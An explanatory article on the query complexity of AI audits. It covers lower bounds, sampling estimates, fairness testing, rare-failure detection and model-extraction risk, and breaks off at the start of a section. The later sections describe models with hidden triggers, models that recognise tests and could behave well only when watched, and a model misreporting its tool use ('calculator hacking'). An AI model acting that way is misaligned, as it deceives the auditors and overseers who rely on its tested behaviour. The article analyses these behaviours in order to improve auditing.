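# How Much Query Access AI Auditors Need: Learning-Theory Lower Bounds and the Risk of Model Extraction

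## What auditors ask of a model, and what a query lower bound says

An AI audit systematically evaluates an AI system against criteria set beforehand, such as a legal limit on discrimination or a developer's own safety claim. The auditor may work for the developer or come from outside. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish external auditors hired by the developer from third-party auditors it did not hire, such as regulators and journalists.

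Outsiders mostly learn about a model by querying it. A query is one input sent to the model and the response it returns. Queries take time and money, and someone has to judge each response, so it matters how many an audit needs. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data it takes to infer a rule, can partly answer that. Its main tool here is the lower bound, a proof that no method can do a task with fewer than a certain number of queries. The smallest number with which some method can do the task, to a stated accuracy and confidence, is the task's query complexity.

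The number of queries an auditor needs depends on how much each response contains, which is disputed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how auditors ask for more access and companies resist because they want to protect trade secrets and private data. Responses can also help someone recover a model's parameters or build a working copy of its behaviour, which researchers call model extraction.

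### Three audit tasks

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The auditor chooses a population of questions, such as those patients really type, draws a sample, has a doctor mark each reply as safe or dangerous, and reports the share marked dangerous. Much of auditing consists of measurements like this. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) reduce accuracy, group fairness, calibration and harmlessness to a small number of them. They count the questions drawn separately from the replies queried and scored, since a doctor's time may cost far more than a question. They prove that the developer's help can reduce the number of replies an auditor has to score, but not the number of fresh questions it has to draw from real use.

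An auditor may instead want to find out whether the chatbot ever gives a dangerous reply. One example settles this, but a search that finds none is hard to interpret because the chatbot may have a trigger, which is an input or a feature of inputs that changes its behavior. If it gives dangerous replies only when a question names one rarely prescribed drug, the overall rate of dangerous replies hardly changes, and an auditor who measured that rate perfectly could still miss the fault.

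The most demanding task is to predict the chatbot's answer to every input. An auditor who can do that can work out the rate and list the dangerous cases without another query, but also holds something close to a copy of the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) distinguishes audits that reconstruct the model and then measure the reconstruction from audits that estimate the property directly. It warns that reconstruction exposes the developer to extraction.

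### What a response contains

A language model writes one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. If z(i) is the logit of token i, the probability of that token is

p(i) = exp z(i) / Σ exp z(j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The system then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Taking logarithms gives ln p(i) = z(i) − ln Σ exp z(j), so someone with the complete list of log-probabilities has every logit except for one constant that all of them share. Kinds of access differ in how much of this process the auditor can see or steer.

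| Access | What the auditor supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | A question | One reply out of the many that the model could have given |
| Sampling settings | A question, and a rule for drawing tokens | A reply drawn with more randomness, or less |
| Top log-probabilities | A question | The reply and, at each position, the likeliest few tokens with their log-probabilities |
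| Full logits | A question | A score for every token in the vocabulary at each position |
| Conditional query | A question and the opening words of the reply | The model's continuation from those words |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples | A modified model, which the auditor can then query |
| Weights | Any computation on the model | The parameters, the internal activations for any input, and the gradients (how the output shifts as each parameter changes) |

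An auditor who sees only sampled text has black-box access, one who has the weights has white-box access, and anything in between is grey-box access. Authors draw these boundaries differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies a read-only view of some activations as grey-box access. It classifies querying a version of the model without safety training, or with the developer's filters switched off, as black-box access, because the auditor still sees only text. A black-box audit can therefore involve much more access than an ordinary customer gets.

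Suppose a patient asks the medical chatbot whether two drugs mix safely, and the chatbot begins its reply with a wrong "Yes" once in a thousand times. An auditor who sees only sampled text would have to ask about a thousand times, on average, to see this error. With the full logits, an auditor can get the probability of that first "Yes" from a single response. With a conditional query, the auditor can supply the "Yes" and read how the model continues.

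Developers sell some of this access to the public, separately from whatever they grant auditors by special arrangement. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, lists a temperature setting from 0 to 2 (higher values make the output more random), log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, and a "logit bias" that lets the caller raise or lower a chosen token's logit by up to 100 before sampling. Support varies between models. OpenAI has also deprecated the setting meant to make repeated requests return the same reply, and does not guarantee that they will. Anthropic supports conditional queries through prefill, in which the caller writes the start of the reply and the model continues it. Its newer models are more restrictive. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if the caller tries to prefill, and Anthropic tells users of that model to leave out the temperature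 setting.

### Membership queries and hypothesis classes

Learning theorists usually start with simpler responses than a chatbot's. In a membership query, which *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies, the learner names one item and is told whether it belongs to an unknown set. In Angluin's poker example, the set contains all pairs of hands in which the first beats the second, and a query names one pair. In the audit, the set contains the questions that the chatbot answers dangerously, and the auditor makes a membership query by asking one question and having the doctor mark the reply.

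Angluin also considered equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a complete description of the set and receives either a "yes" or a counterexample. No developer could answer such a query about a large chatbot, but random checks can stand in for it. A description that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of questions passes q random checks with probability at most (1 − ε)^q. If it is wrong on a tenth of questions, 29 checks bring that probability below 5%.

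This "nearly right, nearly always" standard is the idea behind probably approximately correct learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor that errs on at most a fraction ε of cases. For the chatbot, if ε is 10% and δ is 5%, the method must yield a predictor that is right on at least 90% of questions, and must do so at least 95% of the time.

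How many queries this takes depends on what the auditor already knows. Suppose the chatbot can receive only eight questions, about taking one to eight tablets of a painkiller, and its reply to each is always safe or always dangerous. The hypothesis class is the set of models that the auditor considers possible before asking anything. An auditor with no prior knowledge has to allow all 2⁸ = 256 patterns of safe and dangerous replies. If the auditor knows that a dangerous reply at one dose means dangerous replies at all higher doses, only nine patterns remain, because the dangerous replies can start at any of the eight doses or never occur.

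The version space is the part of the class that is consistent with every answer so far. If the reply about four tablets is safe, the second auditor's version space shrinks from nine patterns to five, because unsafe replies can now start only at five, six, seven or eight tablets, or never.

VC dimension measures how flexible a class is, as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class of 256 patterns has VC dimension 8. The class of nine has VC dimension 1, because it contains patterns that make the reply to any one dose safe or dangerous, but no pattern in which the smaller of two doses is dangerous and the larger is safe. VC dimension alone does not fix the number of membership queries. Suppose the auditor knows that exactly one of the eight questions draws a dangerous reply. That class also has VC dimension 1, but identifying the question can take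 seven queries, whereas in the class of nine, four are always enough to find the dose at which replies become dangerous. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys eight such measures of a class.

### Two models with the same answers

To prove a lower bound, one looks for two models that differ in the audited property but give the same answer to every query in the audit. Any conclusion the auditor reaches is then wrong for at least one of them.

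An auditor with a fixed procedure and a budget of four queries wants to estimate the share of dangerous replies from the eight-question chatbot, for which all 256 patterns are possible. Model A replies safely to everything, so the auditor gets four safe replies. Model B replies safely to those same four questions and dangerously to the other four. The auditor's first question is the same for both models and gets the same answer, so the second question is also the same, and so on to the fourth. Yan and Zhang (2022) prove this step by induction in *Active Fairness Auditing* and use it to bound audits of a fairness measure. Because the auditor gets identical replies from A and B, the reported figure is the same for both. The true rates are 0 and 50%, so that figure is wrong by at least 25 percentage points for at least one of the models.

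With N queries instead of four, 8 − N questions remain unasked and the two rates differ by (8 − N)/8. Any fixed procedure therefore errs by at least (8 − N)/16 on one of the models. An auditor who reports the midpoint of the rates that are still possible never errs by more than that, so the bound is exact for this task.

The same reasoning applies to the search for any dangerous reply. After seven safe replies, the eighth may still be dangerous, so the auditor needs an eighth query to find out. Angluin describes this as a game against an opponent who has not yet settled on a model and answers "no" as long as some candidate would still fit the answers. When exactly one of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits belongs to the unknown set, this opponent can force the learner to make 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For eight inputs, that is seven queries, one fewer than before, because the learner knows that a positive case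 exists and can find the last candidate by elimination.

The table gives the number of queries a fixed procedure needs to guarantee success at each task, for two of the hypothesis classes.

| Task | Any pattern possible (256 models) | Dangerous only from some dose upwards (9 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the rate to within 1/8 | 6 | 2 |
| Find a dangerous reply, or establish that there is none | 8 | 1 |
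| Predict all eight replies | 8 | 4 |

The figures in the last column are small because the auditor already knows enough to rule out the second model. If the reply about eight tablets is safe, then every reply is safe, so one query is enough. Yan and Zhang likewise assume that the regulator knows the hypothesis class, for example that a lender's model is a linear classifier. No auditor of a large language model has a class that is both this small and safe to rely on, which limits how far the small figures apply to such models.

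Real chatbots also sample their answers at random, so a single answer may not be enough to tell two models apart. For example, one may reply dangerously to a certain question 1% of the time and the other 2%. The proof then compares how probable each set of answers is under the two models. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) analyzes a simple case in which the auditor must tell a value of 0 from a value of γ through random noise of variance σ². The number of queries must grow in proportion to σ²/γ², so halving the gap γ requires four times as many queries.

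### Random questions and adaptive questions

Model B worked only because the opponent knew which questions the auditor would ask, and an auditor who picks questions at random prevents that. If B is fixed in advance and the auditor then picks four of the eight questions at random, only one of the 70 possible choices makes B look entirely safe.

The advantage of random sampling grows with the number of inputs. If the chatbot can receive eight million questions, a fixed procedure has to ask more than four million to guarantee an error below 25 percentage points. An auditor who draws questions at random needs only 24 to come within 25 points at least nine times in ten, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true value. Random sampling helps much less with the search task, since 24 draws will almost certainly miss a single bad question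 among eight million.

Adaptive querying, in which the auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers, helps when the hypothesis class has structure. Suppose the painkiller comes in a thousand doses and causes trouble only from some dose upwards. The auditor can find that dose in at most ten queries by halving the remaining range each time. Ten random queries would narrow it only to a gap of about 180 doses on average, if it lies near the middle of the scale. The benefit can disappear when the class is very flexible. Yan and Zhang show that when the VC dimension is much larger than 1/ε², there is some population of inputs and some model on which no adaptive auditor does substantially better than random sampling.

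### Worst case, typical case and computing time

This worst-case bound establishes that any auditor with too small a query budget would fail on at least one model in the class. The chatbot under audit may not be such a model, and most models may be much easier to audit. For typical cases, *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), on fairness audits of language models, reports the smallest number of queries at which the error, averaged over 20 runs, falls below a chosen threshold. That figure is useful for planning an audit of an ordinary product. It gives weaker assurance about a developer who knew how the audit would work and had a reason to pass it, because such a developer can look for a model that is hard to audit.

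Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and point out that other methods might do better with the same resources. A query lower bound, unlike a poor score in such an experiment, rules out success by any auditor that makes fewer queries than the bound requires.

An audit that needs few queries may still take too much computation to carry out. Yan and Zhang describe an auditor that looks ahead through every possible sequence of questions and answers and always picks the question whose less helpful answer leaves the fewest questions still to ask. No fixed procedure needs fewer queries in the worst case. But under standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly, even estimating that number takes impractically long for large classes of models. Keeping an explicit list of the models consistent with the answers so far becomes impractical even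 sooner. With 300 yes-or-no questions and no prior knowledge, the list would start with 2³⁰⁰ models, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Goyal and colleagues vary computing power separately from access and the number of queries. When their simulated auditors estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, extra queries and computing power improved their estimates more than deeper access did. Access to the model's internals was decisive, however, when the auditors had to catch a developer passing off the model's response to a different input as the real one.

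## The case that ordinary queries are enough to measure how often a model fails

An auditor can estimate how often a model fails by sampling its replies, without being able to predict any particular reply, just as pollsters estimate how a country will vote without knowing how each voter decides. The number of queries this takes does not grow with the size of the model, which is the main argument for black-box audits.

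### The sampling bound

Suppose the auditor of the medical chatbot draws n questions independently, and the doctor marks each reply 1 if it is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. Let p be the true share of dangerous replies and p̂ the share in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the figure of 24 random questions earlier, limits the chance of a bad estimate:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

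The auditor wants this chance to be at most δ. Setting the right-hand side to at most δ and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, both ε and δ are 0.05. Then ln 40 is about 3.689, and dividing by 0.005 gives 738 queries. For an error of at most 1 point at the same confidence, the auditor needs 18,445. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra queries than reducing the error, since 99.9% confidence at 5 points requires only 1,521.

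The formula doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the model or the number of questions it could receive. It also holds when a chatbot samples its replies at random, because each mark is still 0 or 1 and p is then the chance that a random question gets a dangerous reply. The auditor does need independent draws and a model that stays the same during the audit.

Because the bound has to hold for every possible rate, it is often pessimistic. If all 738 replies turn out safe, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.41%, since a higher rate would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. (A rare trigger could easily hide below that level.)

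To estimate the difference between two groups' rates to within 5 points, the auditor needs 1,476 replies from each group, or 2,952 in all, which is four times as many as for a single rate. Measuring many properties at once also weakens the guarantee, as Cen and Alur warn, because each measurement is another chance to be wrong. The auditor can compensate by dividing δ among the properties. For 20 properties chosen in advance and marked on the same replies, 1,337 queries keep every estimate within 5 points with 95% confidence.

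### When knowing the type of model helps

Yan and Zhang study whether an auditor could do better by choosing its queries cleverly when measuring demographic parity, the difference between the rates at which a model accepts members of two groups. They assume the auditor knows both the populations and the hypothesis class.

Instead of sampling, an auditor can learn a copy of the model and compute the gap from the copy. If the copy disagrees with the original on at most a share α of people, and the smaller group makes up a share s of the population, the computed gap is off by at most α/s. Learning a simple model can take few queries. For some linear classifiers with d features, an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers needs on the order of d ln(1/ε) queries to reach an error of ε, while random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε². With ten features and an error of 1 percentage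 point, that is about 46 queries compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

Yan and Zhang also give an algorithm for linear classifiers when each group's features follow a normal distribution. The auditor first rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The share of people on each side of the model's decision boundary then depends on a single number, the distance r from the average person to the boundary. The auditor asks about the average person to learn which side that person is on. Then, changing one feature at a time, the auditor repeatedly halves the range to find the value m(i) at which the decision flips. Geometry gives the distance:

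1/r² = 1/m(1)² + 1/m(2)² + … + 1/m(d)².

Suppose the model uses two features, and its decision flips at 1.5 standard deviations on one and 2 on the other. Then r is 1.2, and the normal distribution puts 88.5% of people on the same side of the decision boundary as the average person. If the model accepts the average person, its acceptance rate is 88.5%. The auditor can skip any feature whose flipping point is very far away, because it hardly affects r. The procedure takes about d queries, times a logarithmic factor.

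An auditor who uses this query-efficient method learns where the boundary crosses nearly every axis, which is close to learning the whole model. Yan and Zhang prove that there is no way to use far fewer queries, since any method, randomized or not, needs at least on the order of min(d, 1/ε²). For a lending model with 20 features, the auditor should exploit the model's structure. With many more than 10,000 features and a target of 1 percentage point, random sampling is about as good as any other method.

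The result that adaptive questions barely beat random ones for very flexible classes rests on a lower bound of the same order. The bound holds for every class with a VC dimension d of at least 1,600, provided that ε is at most 1/40. If an auditor asks fewer questions than the bound requires, then for some population and some model the estimate is off by more than ε with probability above 1/8.

In their proof, Yan and Zhang take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and label each one by tossing a slightly biased coin. The coin leans towards acceptance in one scenario and towards rejection in the other. The model's answer on one input is the result of one toss and carries no information about how the other tosses fell, so the auditor gains nothing from picking one unqueried input over another. To find out which way the coin leans, the auditor needs a number of tosses proportional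 to 1/ε², which is also what random sampling needs.

The constants in this proof are very loose. At an error of 1 point, it rules out only budgets of about four queries, even for a very flexible class. The proof is therefore useful for showing how the number of queries grows, but not for estimating that number.

The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of parameters, so large language models are well within the range that favors sampling. An auditor may still save queries by using knowledge about the model that is too limited to define a hypothesis class. If failures cluster in a few topics, for instance, sampling each topic separately and weighting the results can reduce the error. All these results apply to the model as it is during the audit. A guarantee that still holds after the model changes can require far more queries.

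### When checking is cheaper than learning

Computer scientists have studied the gap between checking and learning more generally. *Property Testing and its connection to Learning and Approximation* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron, 1998) began the general study of property testing. A tester must decide whether a function has some property or is far from having it, meaning that the function would have to change on more than a fraction ε of inputs to have the property. For functions in between, either answer is acceptable.

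Their main examples are graphs, which are sets of points with links between some pairs. The tester can query any two points to learn whether a link joins them. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the points can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. The tester only needs to pick a random sample of points, query every pair in it, and check whether the sample can be split this way. For this and several similar problems, Goldreich and colleagues found tests in which the number of queries depends on ε and not on the size of the graph.

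The tester needs fewer queries because it can accept models that almost have the property. A chatbot that breaks a safety rule on only one rare question is very close to a chatbot that never breaks it, so a property tester may pass it. Yan and Zhang point out that one could turn their fairness audit into property testing by dividing the possible gaps into narrow bands and testing whether the model's gap falls in each, but they know of no tester that does this.

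In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020), a prover who may lie proposes a predictor, and a verifier with less data decides whether to accept it. If the verifier knows that some predictor in the class is almost perfect, it can check the proposed one by measuring its error on about 1/ε² random examples. Learning a good predictor takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class. For a given ε, d can be arbitrarily large, so learning can take arbitrarily many more examples than checking.

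Verification is harder when even the best predictor in the class makes many mistakes, because the verifier can't tell whether an error of 15% is excellent or poor without knowing how well the rest of the class does. A prover can sometimes supply evidence about that. Suppose the class consists of rules that label a case dangerous from some dose upwards, and the prover claims that every such rule errs on at least 10% of cases. The prover can support this by reporting that 10% of cases were dangerous at four tablets or fewer and another 10% were safe at five or more. A rule that starts at five tablets or higher gets all the dangerous low-dose cases wrong, and one that starts lower gets all the safe high-dose cases wrong, so the verifier only has to confirm the two percentages.

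Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to a class made of d such rules side by side. The verifier can check all d claims together with about √d samples if it accepts a predictor whose error is at most about twice the best possible. Learning a predictor to the same accuracy takes about d samples, as does estimating the best possible error without a prover.

They also construct a class of predictors for which a prover hardly helps. In the hard case, each predictor is wrong on exactly half of the inputs, so the best one is whichever is wrong on the half that comes up least often. To check the prover's choice, the verifier must find out how often the different inputs come up, which takes about as many samples as learning. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) describes a general limit. Without assumptions about the population, the verifier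 needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples. The paper gives a protocol that reaches this limit for rules that pick out k intervals on a line.

Whether this helps an auditor depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims that a chatbot fails on fewer than 5% of some set of questions, an auditor can usually check this with a few hundred or a few thousand random queries. If the claim is that no comparable model would fail less often, checking it may take as much data as building a rival.

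### Evidence about the finished model

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always get at least black-box access, because other kinds of evidence cannot replace it. Auditors can also find problems by examining the training data, the training procedure, or a "skeleton" that shows the model's architecture without its trained parameters. Around 2017, for example, part of Facebook's news feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional posts. An auditor who had seen that objective might have challenged it. But the same data, procedure or architecture can produce models that behave very differently, so only access to the trained model provides direct evidence about the system the developer releases.

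Black-box tests also have practical advantages. The auditor can run them before release, including on situations that have not come up yet, and reuse them when the developer changes the architecture. The developer keeps the parameters and training data private. Cen and Alur add that human recruiters can misreport their preferences in an audit, while the results of a black-box AI audit are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice".

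That guarantee is overstated, because it holds only if the developer gives the auditor the same system that customers get, with the same filters and hidden instructions, and if the model behaves no differently under test. Cen and Alur themselves list this among the concerns an auditor may have. But their comparison with other kinds of evidence does not depend on the guarantee, because an auditor who reads the training code but never queries the model knows even less about how the product behaves.

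Cen and Alur's case study is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023. It requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools, including selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They see no clear need for anything stronger than black-box access for this audit, as long as the auditor has a suitable set of test cases. The law concerns outcomes, and simple sampling can estimate how often they occur.

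After measuring a failure rate, the auditor still has to decide whether the model complies with the law. Suppose the legal limit on dangerous replies is 10%, and an auditor with 738 queries measures 13%. The true rate could be from 8% to 18%, so the auditor cannot declare a violation if the law presumes that the developer complies, and cannot certify the model if the law presumes the opposite. With 18,445 queries and the same measured rate, the range would be 12% to 14%, and the model would fail under either presumption.

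The presumption also affects how much evidence the auditor gets. Cen and Alur note that if the law presumes compliance, a company has little reason to hand over data, because a shortage of evidence helps the company. The New York rules call for enough data to be "statistically significant" but do not specify which presumption applies.

### The right questions and reliable marks

A failure rate depends on the population of questions it is measured over. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous replies to 10% of questions about drug interactions and to 1% of all others. If half of the auditor's questions are about interactions, the auditor will measure a rate of about 5.5%. If only one in twenty of the questions users ask is about interactions, the true rate is 1.45%. More queries with the auditor's mix of questions will bring the estimate closer to 5.5%, not to the true rate.

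The error from using the wrong population is at most the total variation distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of questions. In general, auditors cannot feasibly measure that distance. Bun and colleagues point out that even testing whether a population described by n yes-or-no features is uniform takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, or about a billion for 60 features.

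One proposal is to compare populations only on a limited class of rules, such as small decision trees. If the class has VC dimension d, a sample on the order of d/ε² is enough to compare a population with a known reference on every rule in the class at once. An auditor could compare test questions with real ones in a similar way. This check would make the measured failure rate reliable only if some rule in the class describes the failures, which the auditor cannot be sure of beforehand.

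An auditor who wants to measure how often a model fails needs a sample of real use, and the developer usually holds those records. Couteau and colleagues' proof implies that no other help from the developer can replace that sample, so records of real use are more useful for this kind of audit than logits or weights.

The marks can be wrong too. Suppose the true rate of dangerous replies is 2%, and the grader wrongly flags 3% of safe replies and misses 10% of dangerous ones. The share flagged is then

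0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7%,

more than double the truth, however many replies the auditor collects. Auditors who know the grader's two error rates can solve this equation for the true rate. But if the estimate of the 3% is wrong by one point, the corrected rate is wrong by about 1.1 points. When failures are rare, the auditor may therefore learn more from having a second doctor recheck a sample of the marks than from thousands of extra queries. Access to the weights would not help here, because somebody would still have to decide which replies are dangerous.

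Reliably marking answers right or wrong takes a lot of work, but there are ways to reduce how much the auditor must do. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers an auditor who wants to know which of two models makes fewer mistakes and can consult two rival experts, at least one of them honest. In the simplest protocol, the auditor sends both experts the same sample of questions, and each expert returns the two models' answers along with the correct ones. If the experts disagree anywhere, the auditor checks one disputed item and from then on trusts whichever expert was right about it.

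A single check is enough, even if the sample is large. The experts still have to do all the work, and the protocol gives no protection if both lie. It would suit a dispute between competing developers, each with a reason to expose the other, better than an audit in which only the developer knows the answers.

### Searching every subgroup

A model can treat two large groups equally and still mistreat people who belong to both. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, in a population where the four combinations of race and sex are equally common.

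| Share accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks race and sex separately finds no difference. Real models show milder versions of this. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making classifiers fair often produced classifiers that passed the test for each single group but substantially violated it where groups overlap.

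Kearns and colleagues count 2^d groups for d protected attributes, which is more than a million for 20. The number of queries needed grows much more slowly, because the auditor can divide δ among all the groups, as with the 20 properties above, and the number of groups appears in the formula only through its logarithm. For 20 attributes, 3,511 random queries are enough to estimate, to within 5 points, the share of the whole population that belongs to each group and gets accepted. The acceptance rate within a small group remains uncertain, since a group that makes up 1% of the population will have only about 35 members in the sample.

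The obstacle is computing time. The auditor has the replies but must still find the worst-treated group among all the candidates. Kearns and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning. If a model rejects older rural women unusually often, then membership in that group helps to predict rejection. Finding a badly treated group therefore means finding a rule that predicts the model's decisions somewhat better than chance, even if no candidate rule predicts them well. In the worst case this is computationally hard, even for very simple rules such as attributes joined by "and".

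The auditor also has to limit which groups count. Any imperfect model is unfair to the group consisting of everyone it misclassifies, so an auditor who could define groups after seeing the results would always find a violation. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider classes of groups with bounded VC dimension.

They are more optimistic about practice, because ordinary learning methods often succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case. On a dataset about crime in American communities, they used simple regression to search for unfairness across groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 protected attributes, then trained classifiers that were approximately fair to every group the search could find. If such a search finds a badly treated group, the auditor can confirm the finding on a fresh sample of its members with the usual number of queries. A search that finds nothing doesn't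 prove that no such group exists, because the method may have missed it.

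## The case that queries alone cannot rule out rare or hidden behaviour

Even after 738 safe replies in a row, the auditor cannot rule out a failure rate just under 0.41%. On a service that handles 1.2 billion conversations a week, that rate would mean almost five million dangerous replies. Some failures matter even if they occur only a few times a year, and someone may have hidden others on purpose.

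### How long a rare failure takes to appear

Suppose each query has probability ε of producing the failure, independently of the others. The first failure then appears after 1/ε queries on average. The chance that m queries all miss it is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−mε). An auditor who wants to see the failure with probability at least 1 − η therefore has enough queries once

m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε.

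For a failure that occurs once in a thousand queries, the formula gives ln 20 / 0.001, or 2,996 queries, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Solving 0.999^m ≤ 0.05 directly gives 2,995, so the formula overestimates by only one query. Estimating the failure's rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take far more queries, about 1.8 million by Hoeffding's inequality.

| How often the failure occurs | Average queries until it appears | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Queries for a 99% chance | Cases in 1.2 billion conversations |
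|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 460,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | about 30 million | about 46 million | 120 |

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If each had one conversation a week, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would happen about 120 times a week. OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a catastrophic failure this rare would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million conversations. By the formula above, the chance of it appearing is about 10%.

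Someone also has to grade the replies. A doctor grading one reply a minute would need about 250 working years to get through 30 million. An automated grader is faster, but if it wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms alongside the three real failures the auditor can expect to find.

A failure can also be an unusual reply to an ordinary question, which an auditor who asks each question once will probably miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always used the most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When its replies were sampled, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 attempts. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 1.6% and 64%, so a test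 with one reply per request could not distinguish the two models.

An automated judge graded those replies, and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would make 63% of perfectly safe requests look harmful. False alarms probably do not explain most of the result, since Olmo-3-7B reached only 18% with the same judge.

### When the test questions differ from the real ones

The detection bound assumes that failures are as common in the audit as in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies models for which this is false. A trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs, but in a much larger share, at least δ, of inputs in use. On inputs with the trigger, the model's expected loss (a measure of harm from 0 to 1) is higher by L. On all other inputs, the model answers exactly as a safe one would. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was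 tested with very little snow but is driven only in a snowy region.

The first theorem concerns a passive auditor, who draws m inputs at random from the test population and then estimates the model's expected loss in use. For at least one of two models, one safe and one with the trigger, the auditor's average error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof again uses two models that give the same answers on inputs without the trigger. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of the test inputs contains the trigger, so the auditor cannot tell which model is under test. The true losses differ by at least δL, so any estimate is wrong by at least δL/2 for one of the models. If a coin toss decides which model the auditor gets, the auditor gets that model half the time, so the expected error in this case is at least δL/4. The constant is somewhat loose, because the errors on the two models always add up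 to at least δL, and counting both would double the bound.

Suppose the medical chatbot answers dangerously whenever a question names one rarely prescribed drug, and only then. On average, the drug appears in one in 100,000 of the auditor's test questions but one in ten of a specialist clinic's questions. The lower bound on the auditor's error for that clinic is still about 2.5 percentage points after 1,000 test questions, and 0.9 percentage points after 100,000.

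If the auditor instead draws questions from the clinic's own records, 29 are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. The large error in this theorem therefore comes from sampling the wrong population, not from black-box access itself, and sampling from records of real use can correct it.

Williams and colleagues tried this remedy at OpenAI. They took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply, and had a newer model write its own. They used automated graders to check for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, they compared the predicted rates with the real ones, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time.

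The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates hardly changed.

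Outside auditors do not have these records, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues also ran their method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its predictions were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private records. They were still accurate enough to tell common failures from uncommon ones, at least in ordinary chat.

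### Models that can recognize a test

Real use may be the trigger. A model that can tell a test from a real conversation could behave well in every test and badly in real use, so that ε is close to 0 and δ is close to 1. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem for eval realism*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that black-box alignment tests are reassuring only to the extent that the model cannot reliably tell the two apart.

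Models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations were much harder to recognize as tests. On this and two other measures of whether a model notices it is being tested, the rates for replayed and real conversations differed by at most a factor of 2.6.

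If a model can recognize nearly every test, running thousands more of the same kind does little to rule out that it behaves differently in deployment. This doesn't show that the model uses that ability to hide anything. Replayed conversations give better evidence because they contain fewer cues that the model is being tested. They are harder to produce for agents, because someone has to simulate the files, websites and services the model uses.

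### When the auditor chooses the questions

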